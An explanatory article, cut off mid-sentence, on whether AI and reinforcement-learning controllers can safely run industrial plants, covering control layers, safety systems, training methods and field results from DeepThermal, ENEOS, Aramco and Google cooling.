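# Is it safe to let AI control energy use and output in industrial plants?

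## How an energy plant is controlled and where AI enters

Power stations, gas plants, chemical works and large cooling systems run mostly under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, computers compare the readings with target values, and valves and motors make the corrections. A few operators watch from a control room. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) dates the discipline of process control to around 1920, when large continuous processes such as ammonia plants and refineries made it impractical to have one operator for each valve.

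Some plants have now added AI controllers, usually to save fuel or raise output. An AI controller chooses its actions using a model or policy learned from data, whereas conventional control uses fixed feedback rules or optimises over a process model that engineers built. A measured fuel saving is no evidence that an AI controller is safe, but people often treat energy savings, reliability and safety as a single claim. To see why they are separate, it helps to know what a plant's control system already does and which part of that work the AI takes over.

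### From the sensor to the valve

In a boiler that makes steam for a turbine, for example, burners heat water in tubes. Steam separates from the water in a vessel at the top, called the drum, and a pump supplies feedwater to replace what leaves as steam. The water level in the drum has to stay within a narrow band. King explains in *Practical Process Control Part 11* that liquid may enter the steam system if the level climbs too high, and the boiler tubes may run short of water if it drops too low. Tubes without water overheat and can burst.

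A transmitter measures the level. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, which is the target value, and computes a correction. The feedwater valve carries out the correction, the level changes, and the transmitter measures it again. Engineers call this cycle a feedback loop. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes it as the basic building block of any control system.

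The most common rule for computing the correction is PID control, short for proportional, integral and derivative. AIChE estimates that 5 billion loops around the world use it. The rule is a sum:

valve signal = bias + K × (e + accumulated e ÷ Ti + Td × rate of change of e)

Here e is the error, the setpoint minus the measured level, and K, Ti and Td are numbers that an engineer picks when tuning the loop. The formula and these numbers then stay the same unless someone changes them. According to Skogestad, the continuous controllers of the 1920s had only the proportional term, which makes a larger correction when the error is larger. They tended to settle away from the setpoint, so operators had to correct the difference by hand. The integral term automates that correction by accumulating the error over time, so the valve keeps moving as long as any error remains. The derivative term responds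 to how fast the error is changing, which lets it act early.

A simple level controller can get even this small task wrong. Suppose the turbine's steam demand suddenly falls from 100 tonnes an hour to 80. Pressure in the drum rises briefly and compresses the steam bubbles in the water. During rapid steaming those bubbles can fill 35% or more of the water space, according to eCampusOntario's *Part 2*, a power-plant textbook, so the level can drop noticeably even though the boiler now needs less water. King calls this effect shrink, and its opposite swell. The controller responds to the drop by adding water. King also notes that feedwater is usually a little cooler than the water in the drum, so adding it collapses some bubbles and at first lowers the level it is meant to raise. This can make a tightly tuned loop oscillate.

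The standard remedy dates from the days of pneumatic instruments and is called three-element control, because it measures steam flow and water flow as well as level. It starts from the steam flow, 80 tonnes an hour. The level controller adds a small trim, say 2, because the level is slightly low. The sum, 82, becomes the setpoint of a separate flow controller, which moves the valve until the water meter reads 82. This is called a cascade, because one controller's output is the next one's setpoint. Higher layers of plant control usually connect in the same way, by changing a setpoint and leaving the loop below to reach it.

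These calculations run in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers, which also drive the operators' screens. Loops at this level act within seconds. An operator can change a setpoint from the screen, or switch a loop to manual and set the valve position directly. The control scheme may also change with the state of the plant. For start-up and very low load, large boilers may use a simpler scheme that measures only the water level and has its own smaller valve, as eCampusOntario describes. Some switch automatically to three-element control when the load passes a preset point. Good performance at full load is therefore little evidence that a controller will work well during start-up.

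### The slower layers and the separate one

A boiler's control loops disturb one another. More fuel raises the steam pressure, the fire then needs more air, and the drum level moves with the pressure. Model predictive control (MPC) handles several such variables together. At every step it takes the latest measurements, uses a process model to predict the plant's behavior a fixed number of steps ahead, and searches for the series of control moves with the lowest total penalty. The penalty grows as the predicted values stray from their setpoints. The search treats operating limits as constraints. These are values that process variables should not cross, set to protect people, equipment, product or the environment. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) gives a formulation in which MPC makes only the first move of the series,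 then measures and plans again.

How fast MPC does this varies. *Economic model predictive control of integrated energy systems* (2022) simulates an energy system in which the controller that tracks the setpoints samples every 5 seconds and looks 12 steps, or one minute, ahead. According to the website Zero Instrument, a weaker source, advanced process control, which includes MPC, works on a scale of minutes. Many plants don't use MPC. Skogestad, who openly prefers simpler schemes, reports that it became common in refining and petrochemicals at the end of the 1980s and then spread to other process industries much more slowly than expected. On a boiler without MPC, extra PID loops and the operator handle coordination.

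A person or a program still has to choose the setpoints. Where a plant automates this, an economic optimiser uses prices, demand and a steady-state model (one that describes the plant once it has settled) to compute the setpoints that give the lowest cost or the highest yield within the limits. Himmel and colleagues put its timescale at hours to a few days. In a boiler house, it might decide how three boilers share the load, what pressure they run at and how much air they burn with. Most of the economic gain comes from this level. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) says the main impact of PID control is technical and that a significant economic effect usually requires control that optimises the setpoints of the PID loops. Vendors who promise fuel savings from AI therefore have good reason to target setpoints too.

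A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control, that brings the process to a safe state when a variable crosses a limit. On the boiler, it might have its own level sensors and fuel shut-off valves. If the water falls below the trip level, the SIS cuts the fuel, regardless of what the DCS is doing. The SIS may go years without a demand, which is an event in which the process reaches a state where a protection system must act. When a demand occurs, the SIS may have only seconds or a few minutes to finish acting before damage starts. It covers only the hazards for which its designers included a sensor and a trip.

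### Where a learned model can go

Himmel and colleagues point out that machine learning can support or replace each of the normal control layers, from the PID loop to the economic optimiser. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, mostly lists more modest uses, in which models detect equipment anomalies, predict maintenance needs or make recommendations to an operator.

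Where a plant uses a model matters at least as much as the model's quality. For example, a model might use the load and the fuel to estimate the flue-gas oxygen level at which the boiler burns the least fuel. Too much air carries heat up the stack, while too little leaves carbon monoxide and unburned fuel. On some days, the estimate might be too low by the same amount wherever the plant uses it.

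| What the AI does | Effect of the low estimate | What still stands between the error and the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a value | A wrong number appears on a screen | The operator, the DCS limits, the existing loops, the SIS |
| Recommends a setpoint | The operator receives a proposal to cut the air | The operator's judgement, the DCS limits, the existing loops, the SIS |
| Writes a setpoint to the existing loops | The air loop reduces the flow until the oxygen matches | The DCS limits on the setpoint, the loop's gradual response, the SIS |
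| Moves the air damper directly | The damper closes at the next step | Any limit on the damper signal, the SIS |

When an AI only writes setpoints, the PID loop still corrects for a sticking damper or a sudden change in load. An AI that moves the damper directly has fewer barriers around it and also has to make those corrections itself, within seconds. If a setpoint-writing program crashes, the loop can keep holding the last setpoint, which may be poor but is steady. After a crash in a program that moves the damper, nothing regulates the air until the fallback (the planned return from AI control to conventional or manual control) takes over. CISA asks for a fallback in every process that uses AI, and notes that strict timing requirements matter more where the AI takes an active part in control.

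The prediction in the top row of the table is harmless only as long as it is just displayed on a screen. Plants also use estimates in place of measurements. When a controller acts on an estimated level, the prediction becomes part of the control loop, and the controller will move the valve even if the estimate is wrong. King mentions that engineering standards can require plants to measure the true liquid level in a steam drum rather than infer it from other readings.

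The table mainly distinguishes between advisory and closed-loop AI. In advisory mode, the AI recommends a change and an operator decides whether to make it. In closed-loop mode, the AI's output goes to the plant without an operator approving each action. (Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly for any feedback loop, including an ordinary PID controller with no AI.) CISA draws a similar line between passive and active AI and urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies want owners to limit active control without a human in the loop. They are stricter about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which they say almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant.

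Some AI controllers only predict, and a conventional optimiser or a person picks the action. In reinforcement learning (RL), the program learns to choose the action itself, from trials in a simulator or on the plant, or from recorded data. The state is the condition of the plant as the controller measures it, for instance steam flow, pressure and flue-gas oxygen. The action is what the controller may change, such as the oxygen setpoint. After each action the program receives a reward, a number that might rise when the boiler burns less fuel and fall when carbon monoxide appears. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that produces the most reward over time.

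Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, illustrate this with a process at medium temperature. The controller selects high coolant flow, and the temperature then has a 90% chance of falling and a 10% chance of staying the same because of a disturbance. A policy trained to minimise costs (equivalent to maximising rewards) does well on average over such outcomes, but only on what those costs include. The survey covers RL at several levels of the hierarchy. Some researchers use it to tune PID loops and others to choose setpoints. In one design, an RL agent sets the economic schedule while an MPC system beneath it enforces the constraints. In principle, this keeps the limits out of the learned part.

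### Safe, reliable, secure

Safety is the absence of harm to people, equipment and the environment. Reliability is continued correct function, and security is resistance to attack. CISA uses "safety" only for physical safety and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. A plant system can easily have one of these properties without the others, but everyday talk of "safe AI" blurs them together.

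An air controller can work exactly as specified and still leave a boiler unsafe. It might run for a year without a fault, hold the oxygen within a tenth of a percentage point of the setpoint, and never lose contact with the DCS. But if the setpoint came from trials with dry fuel, it will be too low on days when the plant burns wet fuel, which needs more air. On those days unburned gas collects in the furnace, where it can ignite.

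An AI that looks for abnormal patterns and has the authority to shut the boiler down might raise a false alarm twice a week. Each time, the fuel valves close and the boiler cools. Nobody is hurt, but the factory has no steam. This is safe but unreliable, and it can be expensive. On an offshore oil field, one misstep in a shutdown or restart can cost as much as a week of production, according to *No Boots on Deck*, a trade-press article in POWER on autonomous operation. Repeated false alarms may also make the plant less safe. Each one leads to another start-up, which has its own control scheme and requires a good deal of work from the operators, and CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error.

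Security matters in both cases, because an attacker who alters the data can make a sound controller cause harm. CISA recommends that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the control network. An AI system that only gives advice can work this way from outside the network, but one that writes setpoints from outside needs a path back in, which an attacker may also use.

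To test whether it is safe to let AI control a plant, the question must specify the AI's decisions, the plant states, the protection and the human role. Adjusting an oxygen setpoint within a narrow range is a different decision from positioning the feedwater valve. Steady load, rapid load changes and start-up put different demands on the controller and may even run under different control schemes. The protection should be specified in enough detail to show which hazards the SIS covers and what limits the DCS puts on the AI's output. POWER recommends that operators retain final authority, but that could describe a person who approves every move or one who can only switch the AI off. The safety question is therefore very different for an AI that proposes small oxygen changes to an operator at steady load, on a boiler whose SIS trips on low water and loss of flame, than for one that controls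 the feedwater valve by itself during start-up.

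## How a controller learns to raise a plant's efficiency

An RL program learns from examples, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the state that followed. To find a better oxygen setpoint for a boiler, the program needs many examples, including some in which the setpoint turned out badly. The source of the examples, whether a simulator, stored data or the running plant, affects who bears the risk of the mistakes and what errors remain in the finished policy.

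### Simulators, live plants and records

A controller can make mistakes in a simulator without doing any harm. It can run a simulated furnace with too little air ten thousand times, and it can practise start-ups and equipment failures that happen once a year in the real plant, provided someone has modelled them. The Japanese chemical company ENEOS Materials trained its controller in a simulator before using it on a plant.

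The risk comes when the policy moves from the simulator to the plant. Simulators have trouble capturing how real chemical processes behave, so the policy performs worse in the plant. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) calls this the sim-to-real gap. Training can make the gap larger than the simulator's average error would suggest. If the simulator understates carbon monoxide at low oxygen, it will overstate the reward for running there, and a policy that maximises reward will settle at that oxygen level. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) warns that inaccurate simulated dynamics can lead to unsafe actions.

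Training on the running plant avoids this gap, but the program has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. Lin, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, note that RL usually needs extensive random exploration, especially early on, which can destabilise a process. *Safe Deployment* describes putting partly trained agents on production plants as infeasible for both safety and economic reasons. Live training would also be slow, since a million trials at one decision every 30 seconds take 347 days. Su and colleagues find it mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management, and some commercial cooling systems have learned this way.

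Training a controller only on stored data is called offline RL. It adds no new risk during training, and the data comes from the real plant, including its worn valves. But the records contain only what operators and existing controllers did, and a well-run boiler spends most of its time near a few settings. For example, if nobody ever burned wet fuel at 2% oxygen, the records don't show what would happen.

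The program may also misjudge such an action badly. Many RL methods learn a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. They train it towards a target:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose three next actions are each truly worth 10, but the records contain only one of them. The estimate for that one might be close to 10, while the estimates for the other two are mostly guesswork, say 7 and 14. The formula uses the highest estimate, 14, and the error carries into the value of the preceding state, then into the one before it. A program on a live plant would eventually try the overrated action, receive 10 and correct its estimate, but a program limited to fixed records can't make that test.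 Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, describe the result as gross overestimation, with policies that exploit value that doesn't exist.

The usual remedies keep the policy near the data. Implicit Q-learning never evaluates actions missing from the records, and conservative Q-learning lowers its estimates of their value. HOFLON, which Durkin and Mercangöz developed at Imperial College London with Stolte of Shell, learns a description of past operation and, separately, the value of actions. At each step, an optimiser looks for the action with the highest value, minus penalties for straying from past operation and for moving the controls too quickly. In case studies of a polymerisation reactor's start-up and a paper machine's change of grade, HOFLON's average reward was higher than that of the best run in the records. However, a large enough estimated value can still outweigh the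 penalty for straying from past operation.

Records are also a poor way to check a finished policy. The standard method weights recorded outcomes by how likely the new policy is to choose the same actions. Bloor and colleagues explain that this often fails in process plants because most industrial controllers are deterministic. If the old controller always chose 3.0% oxygen in some state and the new policy chooses 2.8%, the weight is zero and the data provides no estimate. Someone then has to test the policy on a simulator or the plant.

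### DeepThermal, a coal-boiler system from 2021

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) covers all of these steps for coal-fired power stations in China. The results come from the system's developers, who did the research at the company JD Technology. Most modern units already reach a combustion efficiency of 90 to 94%. The developers estimate that another half a per cent on a 600-megawatt (MW) unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

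The system drew on more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. The team merged sensors that monitored similar conditions and merged controls that worked together, which left 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions, depending on the plant. One to two years of operation, sampled every 20 to 30 seconds, typically gave one to two million records. The team left out very old data because equipment changes and wear had altered the patterns.

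The reward was a weighted sum:

r = 0.8 × efficiency + 0.2 × emissions term

The emissions term rises as the unit produces less nitrogen oxides (NOx). The developers gave efficiency the larger weight because it is the primary concern of many power plants. Operating limits enter separately. Violating a limit on load, furnace pressure or temperature adds a cost c, and experts decide how heavily each kind of violation counts. Training then looks for the policy that solves this problem:

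maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ l

E stands for the average over possible runs, and l is a threshold. To enforce the constraint, the program subtracts λ × (expected cost − l) from the reward. The multiplier λ grows while the expected cost is above l and shrinks when it is below, so the penalty for violations rises until the policy avoids enough of them. Because the constraint limits only the average cost, individual violations can still occur.

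A policy trained on the records alone would have stayed close to what the operators were already doing, so the team trained a neural network on the records to simulate the plant. The network's structure follows the physics, with a part for the coal mills feeding a part for the furnace, which feeds a part for the steam system. It predicted better than four standard methods on both error measures in the paper. The size of its errors is less clear, because the published root-mean-square error is smaller than the mean absolute error, which is impossible for a single set of predictions.

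A simulator learned from records is least reliable for conditions with few records, and two filters are meant to limit the resulting errors. The sensitivity filter adds small random disturbances to the simulator's inputs and measures how much the predictions vary. If a tiny change in a damper position produces a very different prediction for the furnace, that prediction is probably unreliable, and the program discards the simulated step. The cut-off is based on how much the simulator's predictions vary on the real records.

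The density filter applies to the steps that remain. Another neural network estimates how common each combination of state and action is in the records. Simulated steps that resemble past operation keep their full reward, and rarer ones lose part of it:

adjusted reward = r ÷ (1 + κ × shortfall)

The shortfall is how far the estimated density lies below a threshold, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 5, the value the team used in its benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward.

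Both filters are sensible, but neither measures danger. A prediction can be stable under small disturbances and still be wrong. If a sensor has read low for two years, the simulator has learned the low readings, and comparing it with the plant's records won't reveal the error. How rare a state is also doesn't determine whether it is hard on the equipment. To test the cost constraint, the team used a simulated running robot with a limit on the torque in its joints. The robot's cumulative cost stayed below all three thresholds they tried. This shows that the method can respect a limit on average in a well-understood simulation, but not that it can do so in a real boiler.

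### What the field tests measured

DeepThermal worked in advisory mode. Its screen showed the current value of each control with the recommended value beneath it, in red if the difference was large and yellow if it was medium. Someone typed in information that no sensor supplied, such as the chemical properties of the coal. The developers planned to retrain the policy every few months as the equipment aged.

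Four power stations used the system, and Zhan and colleagues published detailed tests from two of them, Nanning and Langfang. In each test, operators started from their existing settings and applied the system's recommendations, and the team compared the resulting efficiency with its initial value.

| Station | Load | Length of test | Maximum gain in combustion efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.52% |
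| Nanning | 290 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.31% |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.48% |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 79 minutes | 0.65% |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 63 minutes | 0.56% |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 125 minutes | 0.51% |

These figures are percentage points. At 200 MW, for example, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%. Other measurements changed as expected with better combustion. In the same test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, so less heat left through the stack, and NOx fell from about 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre. At 300 MW, the carbon left in the fly ash dropped from 0.56% to 0.38%. At Nanning, ash carbon, flue-gas oxygen and exhaust temperature all fell, while NOx stayed roughly level.

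The advice probably helped, but probably by less than the table suggests. Each figure compares the maximum during the test with a starting value. Efficiency fluctuates, so the highest reading in an hour will usually be higher than the first even if nothing has changed. The test had no comparison period in which operators tried equally hard without the system, and they may well have paid closer attention than usual. Coal quality can also drift. A better design would switch the advice on and off at random over several weeks and compare average fuel use at the same load.

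The tests provide much less evidence about safety in closed-loop mode. An operator decided whether to follow the policy's recommendations and could have ignored a bad one without leaving any trace in the efficiency curve, so the tests evaluated the operator and the policy together. In closed-loop mode, the policy could apply its own output every 20 to 30 seconds, and each action would affect the state it received next. An operator who makes changes at a human pace interrupts that cycle.

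The six tests were also short, totaling at most nine hours, and each took place at one load setting. The events that matter most for safety, such as a lost fan, a blocked coal feeder or a fast load change, may come years apart, so nine quiet hours provide almost no information about them. Zhan and colleagues say that the system ensured safe operation at all four stations and passed acceptance checks by industry experts. That claim is reasonable for advice given to trained operators, but it doesn't carry over to a policy that runs without them.

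### Learning the settings of a familiar controller

DeepThermal's policy is a neural network that can propose any combination of values for its 30 to 50 actions. Some recent work gives the learner much less freedom by keeping a control structure that engineers already know and using RL only to set its parameters.

PID loops are an obvious place to start. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with model-based prediction to adapt a PID controller, and *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) builds the PID rule into the policy. In the second design, a neural network sets the tuning numbers as the operating point changes, and the PID rule turns them into a control move. In simulations of a stirred-tank reactor, this design better handled disturbances that the agent could not observe in training.

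Lin and colleagues object that a PID-style policy can't change its structure when measurements are noisy, and that its derivative term amplifies the noise. For batch processes, they start from iterative learning control, an established method that corrects each batch using the errors of previous ones. Their RL agent first trains offline, guided by such a controller. On the actual process, control then passes to the agent through a weighted combination of the two.

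*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) applies the idea to a whole batch. Many batch plants follow an operating recipe, an ordered list of steps with conditions for moving on. To fill and empty a tank, for example, the recipe might start the pump at a set rate, wait until the tank reaches a set level, hold for a set time and then open the outlet. Experts usually choose these values from experience and seldom revise them.

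The test case was a simulated industrial reactor that turns monomer into polymer. Its recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including how quickly the feed ramps up, the reactor temperature to hold, the gains of the outer temperature controller and the conditions that end a phase. The RL agent picks each number when the recipe reaches it, based on the reactor's current state. Ordinary PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) then carry out the phase.

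Brandner and Lucia tried the learned recipes on 50 batches with new starting conditions. The batches finished on average more than an hour sooner than with a recipe that used reasonable fixed numbers, and none violated any constraints. In direct RL, the agent sets the feed and two cooling-water temperatures itself. Of 288 agents trained this way, only 58 completed all 50 batches within the five hours allowed for each, and only two of those violated constraints in fewer than 5% of the states they passed through. The best one still violated constraints in 1.54% of states and was slower than the fixed recipe.

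Most of the difference probably comes from the number of decisions each agent makes. The direct agent averaged 6.3 violations per batch. At a violation rate of 1.54% of states, that implies roughly 400 states per batch, and the agent chooses three inputs in each. The recipe agent makes about 14 choices in total. Its policies are tolerable even at the start of training because the PI loops still track a temperature and the steps still come in the right order. Learning levelled off within 40,000 iterations.

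The result is also easier to read. Before the phase begins, an engineer can check an instruction such as "hold this temperature until the reactor contains this mass", compare its numbers with last month's, and reject any outside an approved range. The neural network that picked the numbers is still opaque, and numbers that are each within a safe range may be unsafe in combination. But the engineer knows what the plant will try to do for the next phase, which they couldn't tell from the latest valve position chosen by a free policy.

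Zero violations in 50 batches is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 6%. Training and testing used the same reactor model, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between simulation and a real plant. Brandner and Lucia list a real-world trial as future work. They also based the recipe's structure on the behavior of an MPC controller that had the exact model, so the learned recipe is partly a product of MPC.

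### When a good process model exists

That MPC controller was the fastest of all the methods in the reactor study. With an accurate process model and enough computing time, MPC can work out good actions without trial and error. Bloor and colleagues count its explicit constraints as a major advantage over RL. However, those constraints apply to the model's predictions, so the plant may still violate them if the model is inaccurate.

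One might expect RL to win as soon as the model is wrong. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, found that this depends on the error. They compare ordinary MPC with an imaginary version that knows every disturbance in advance, and calculate the average share of cost that perfect knowledge would save:

knowledge advantage = average of (1 − cost with perfect knowledge ÷ cost of ordinary MPC)

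A value near 0 means there is almost nothing to gain from learning. If the value is high, the next step is to check whether the model's errors follow a pattern related to the state and the action, because a model can't learn to predict random noise.

For a simulated stirred-tank reactor whose model had the wrong reaction rates, the knowledge advantage was 0.003. The reactor changed slowly enough for MPC to measure the effect of its errors and correct them. Schulte and colleagues still trained RL agents on it, running each of two algorithms five times. None of the better algorithm's five runs beat MPC, and their average cost was 1% higher. On a different problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, one RL algorithm beat MPC in all five runs, by about 8% on average, when friction and an uneven track exerted a force that the model left out. The other algorithm failed to converge. When the disturbance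 on the cart was pure noise, MPC did better.

These are small simulated problems, and the screening method took more than two hours on a system with ten measured outputs. A coal unit with over 100 state variables is a much larger problem. But many units in process plants, like the reactor, are slow and have reasonable models, and for those the result means that anyone proposing RL should have to justify it.

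MPC also has a longer industrial record. Durkin and colleagues cite reports that polyethylene plants using it switched between product grades 25 to 50% faster and raised throughput by about 7%. Paper mills have sustained 28 to 35% faster grade changes. A developer who offers an RL controller for such a plant should compare it with well-tuned MPC, since beating manual operation or an old PID scheme doesn't show that the learning was necessary.

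The case for RL is strongest where a model is missing, too expensive to build or too slow to solve. According to Su and colleagues, model-based methods need heavy computation during operation, while RL needs intensive training beforehand but then produces an action quickly. Zhan and colleagues rejected MPC for coal units because of the modelling effort and the time needed to optimise so many variables at once. However, they still built a predictive model, which an MPC controller could in principle have used, so their objection rests mainly on computing time. That objection is weaker for advice that operators apply over an hour than for control that acts within seconds.

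Engineers can combine MPC and RL. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) starts with an MPC controller, which provides a reasonable policy from the first day, and uses RL to adjust it. This needs far less blind exploration than starting with an untrained neural network, and engineers can still inspect the process model and its constraints.

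## What AI controllers have done in working plants

DeepThermal worked only in advisory mode. A few other plants have run AI controllers in closed-loop mode. All the results in the table come from people who built, sold or ran the systems.

| Plant and equipment | What the AI changes | Compared with | Period | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Japan: distillation column | Two valves | Manual control | 35 days in 2022, then routine use | About 40% less steam |
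| Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia: acid gas removal unit | Not specified | Not stated | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |
| Google data centres: cooling | Cooling settings, every 5 minutes | Past performance | Nine months to mid-2018 | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
| A university and a commercial building: chillers | Setpoints and pumps, every 5 minutes | Tuned rules, on alternate days | Three months each | 9% and 13% less energy |
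| Purdue University, US: research reactor | An auxiliary control rod | None | Not stated | Steady power |

### Two valves at a rubber plant

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber. At its Yokkaichi plant, a distillation column purifies butadiene, one of the ingredients, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The column gets its heat from waste heat and steam. Using more waste heat saves steam, but the liquid level in the column has to stay steady because swings can spoil the product.

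Operators used to manage this by hand, adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article covers a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Yokogawa, the Japanese control-systems company that supplied the AI, also sponsored the article.

Sakura said ENEOS didn't want to replace PID or advanced process control where they already worked. ENEOS looked for a task that still needed frequent operator action and had useful process data, and the two valves qualified. Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the DCS and with advanced process control.

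The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. Yokogawa used FKDPP, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller in it. Engineers then examined the controller's moves and trained it further if they couldn't explain its behavior or the energy benefit was unclear. The controller then ran in advisory mode for six months, during which operators reviewed the valve settings it recommended and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS).

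Closed-loop control started on 17 January 2022. The AI ran both valves for 35 days (840 hours) with no manual takeover and no off-spec product. Operators making adjustments every 15 minutes would have made about 3,400 rounds of them. Yokogawa says the AI changed the valve settings itself, which gave it more direct control than a program that writes setpoints for existing loops. ENEOS put rule-based limits on the AI and kept the DCS alarms and interlocks active. Interlocks automatically block or stop equipment under unsafe conditions. Operators could also stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation.

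The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for about a year in total, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C and the composition of the feed changed from day to day. In March 2023 the two companies announced that ENEOS would adopt the controller permanently. Their joint release, Yokogawa (2023), reports that the controller cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control.

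A footnote in the release defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of the steam the column used. If holding the level took half of the column's steam, for example, the total would have fallen by 20%. The companies report the percentage saved but not the number of tonnes.

Sakura said that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems. This is a substantial record for one column, but it covers more than one version of the controller. According to the 2023 release, the same AI control model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown. Yokogawa's case page describes a new version with higher stability, which started in April 2022 after the maintenance shutdown, and mentions that staff were working on another. Both accounts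 may be true, if the old model would have kept working and the new one was better. In that case, the first version ran for the 840 hours and the second for most of the year-long trial.

### A gas plant with preliminary results

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm at Fadhili, where Aramco runs several AI agents on an acid gas removal unit. The unit uses an amine solution to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas, then heats the solution with steam to drive off the gases so that the plant can reuse the solution. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and power use by roughly 5%, and calls these results preliminary. Operators also reported that the unit ran more steadily and needed far fewer manual interventions.

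The rollout resembled the one at ENEOS. Yokogawa trained the agents in a detailed simulator, tested them there against a wide range of disturbances, introduced them one subsection at a time and left the plant's safety and interlock functions intact.

The Fadhili figures are harder to assess because Engineer Live gives neither a baseline nor a test period. Raw gas varies in composition, and gas with less hydrogen sulphide needs less amine and less steam to clean. Comparing a month of sour gas with a month of sweeter gas could show a 10% saving even if the AI had no effect. Aramco may well have corrected for this, but no one else can check that from the published numbers.

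Engineer Live also claims that, unlike MPC, the algorithm needs no predefined model and can adapt to scenarios it was not trained on. The first claim is doubtful in practice because the project, like DeepThermal, began with a simulator that MPC could in principle also have used. The article reports no test of the second claim. ENEOS and Fadhili used the same supplier and algorithm, so they are weaker evidence for RL in general than two independent projects would be.

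### Cooling systems, with a better comparison

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy in data-centre cooling. Operators learned from it, for instance, that spreading the cooling load over more machines saved energy, but they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the companies then moved to closed-loop control. Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, uses neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted combination of actions to the data centre.

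Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- The software estimates its own uncertainty and discards actions it has low confidence in.
- Both the cloud software and the local control system check each action against their own constraints.
- The cloud and the plant stay in constant communication.
- The system monitors continuously for violated constraints.
- If it detects a violation, it switches automatically to a neutral state.
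- The switch is smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
- Conventional rules stand ready as a backup.
- An operator can override the AI at any time.

Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings in return.

The improvement in cooling efficiency under Google's AI controller, compared with past performance, grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Google measured it in kilowatts per ton of cooling, which corrects for how much cooling the servers needed but not for weather, since a ton of cooling takes less energy when the outside air is cold. The published graph uses twelve-month averages, which smooth out seasonal differences, but the measured improvement would still include gains from any repairs, new equipment or better habits since the baseline period.

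This may not have been RL, though people often assume it was. Gamble and Gao never use the term. They describe networks that predict and software that searches for the best action, which an engineer could build without RL. The evidence that it was RL comes from a later paper from DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022). They call their algorithm RL and say it is similar to the one in Google's data centres.

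Luo and colleagues ran their controller on two chiller plants, which cool water and send it round a building. One plant was at a university and the other was in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller set water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps, using 50 of the 176 available measurements. A hand-written rule set how many chillers ran, because a chiller could start and stop no more than once in two hours and the learned model covered only the next 15 minutes.

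The existing records were poor training data. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its actions hardly varied, and a network trained on its data often predicted energy use from the other measurements without using the actions at all. The team dealt with this partly by training only on data from the AI's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much from the old rules. They collected around 300 examples a day and retrained the model daily.

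At each step the controller generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that respected 59 constraints on the actions themselves. An ensemble of ten networks then predicted the effect of each candidate on energy use and on 24 further constraints, such as water temperature. A candidate with an upper limit survived only if

average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

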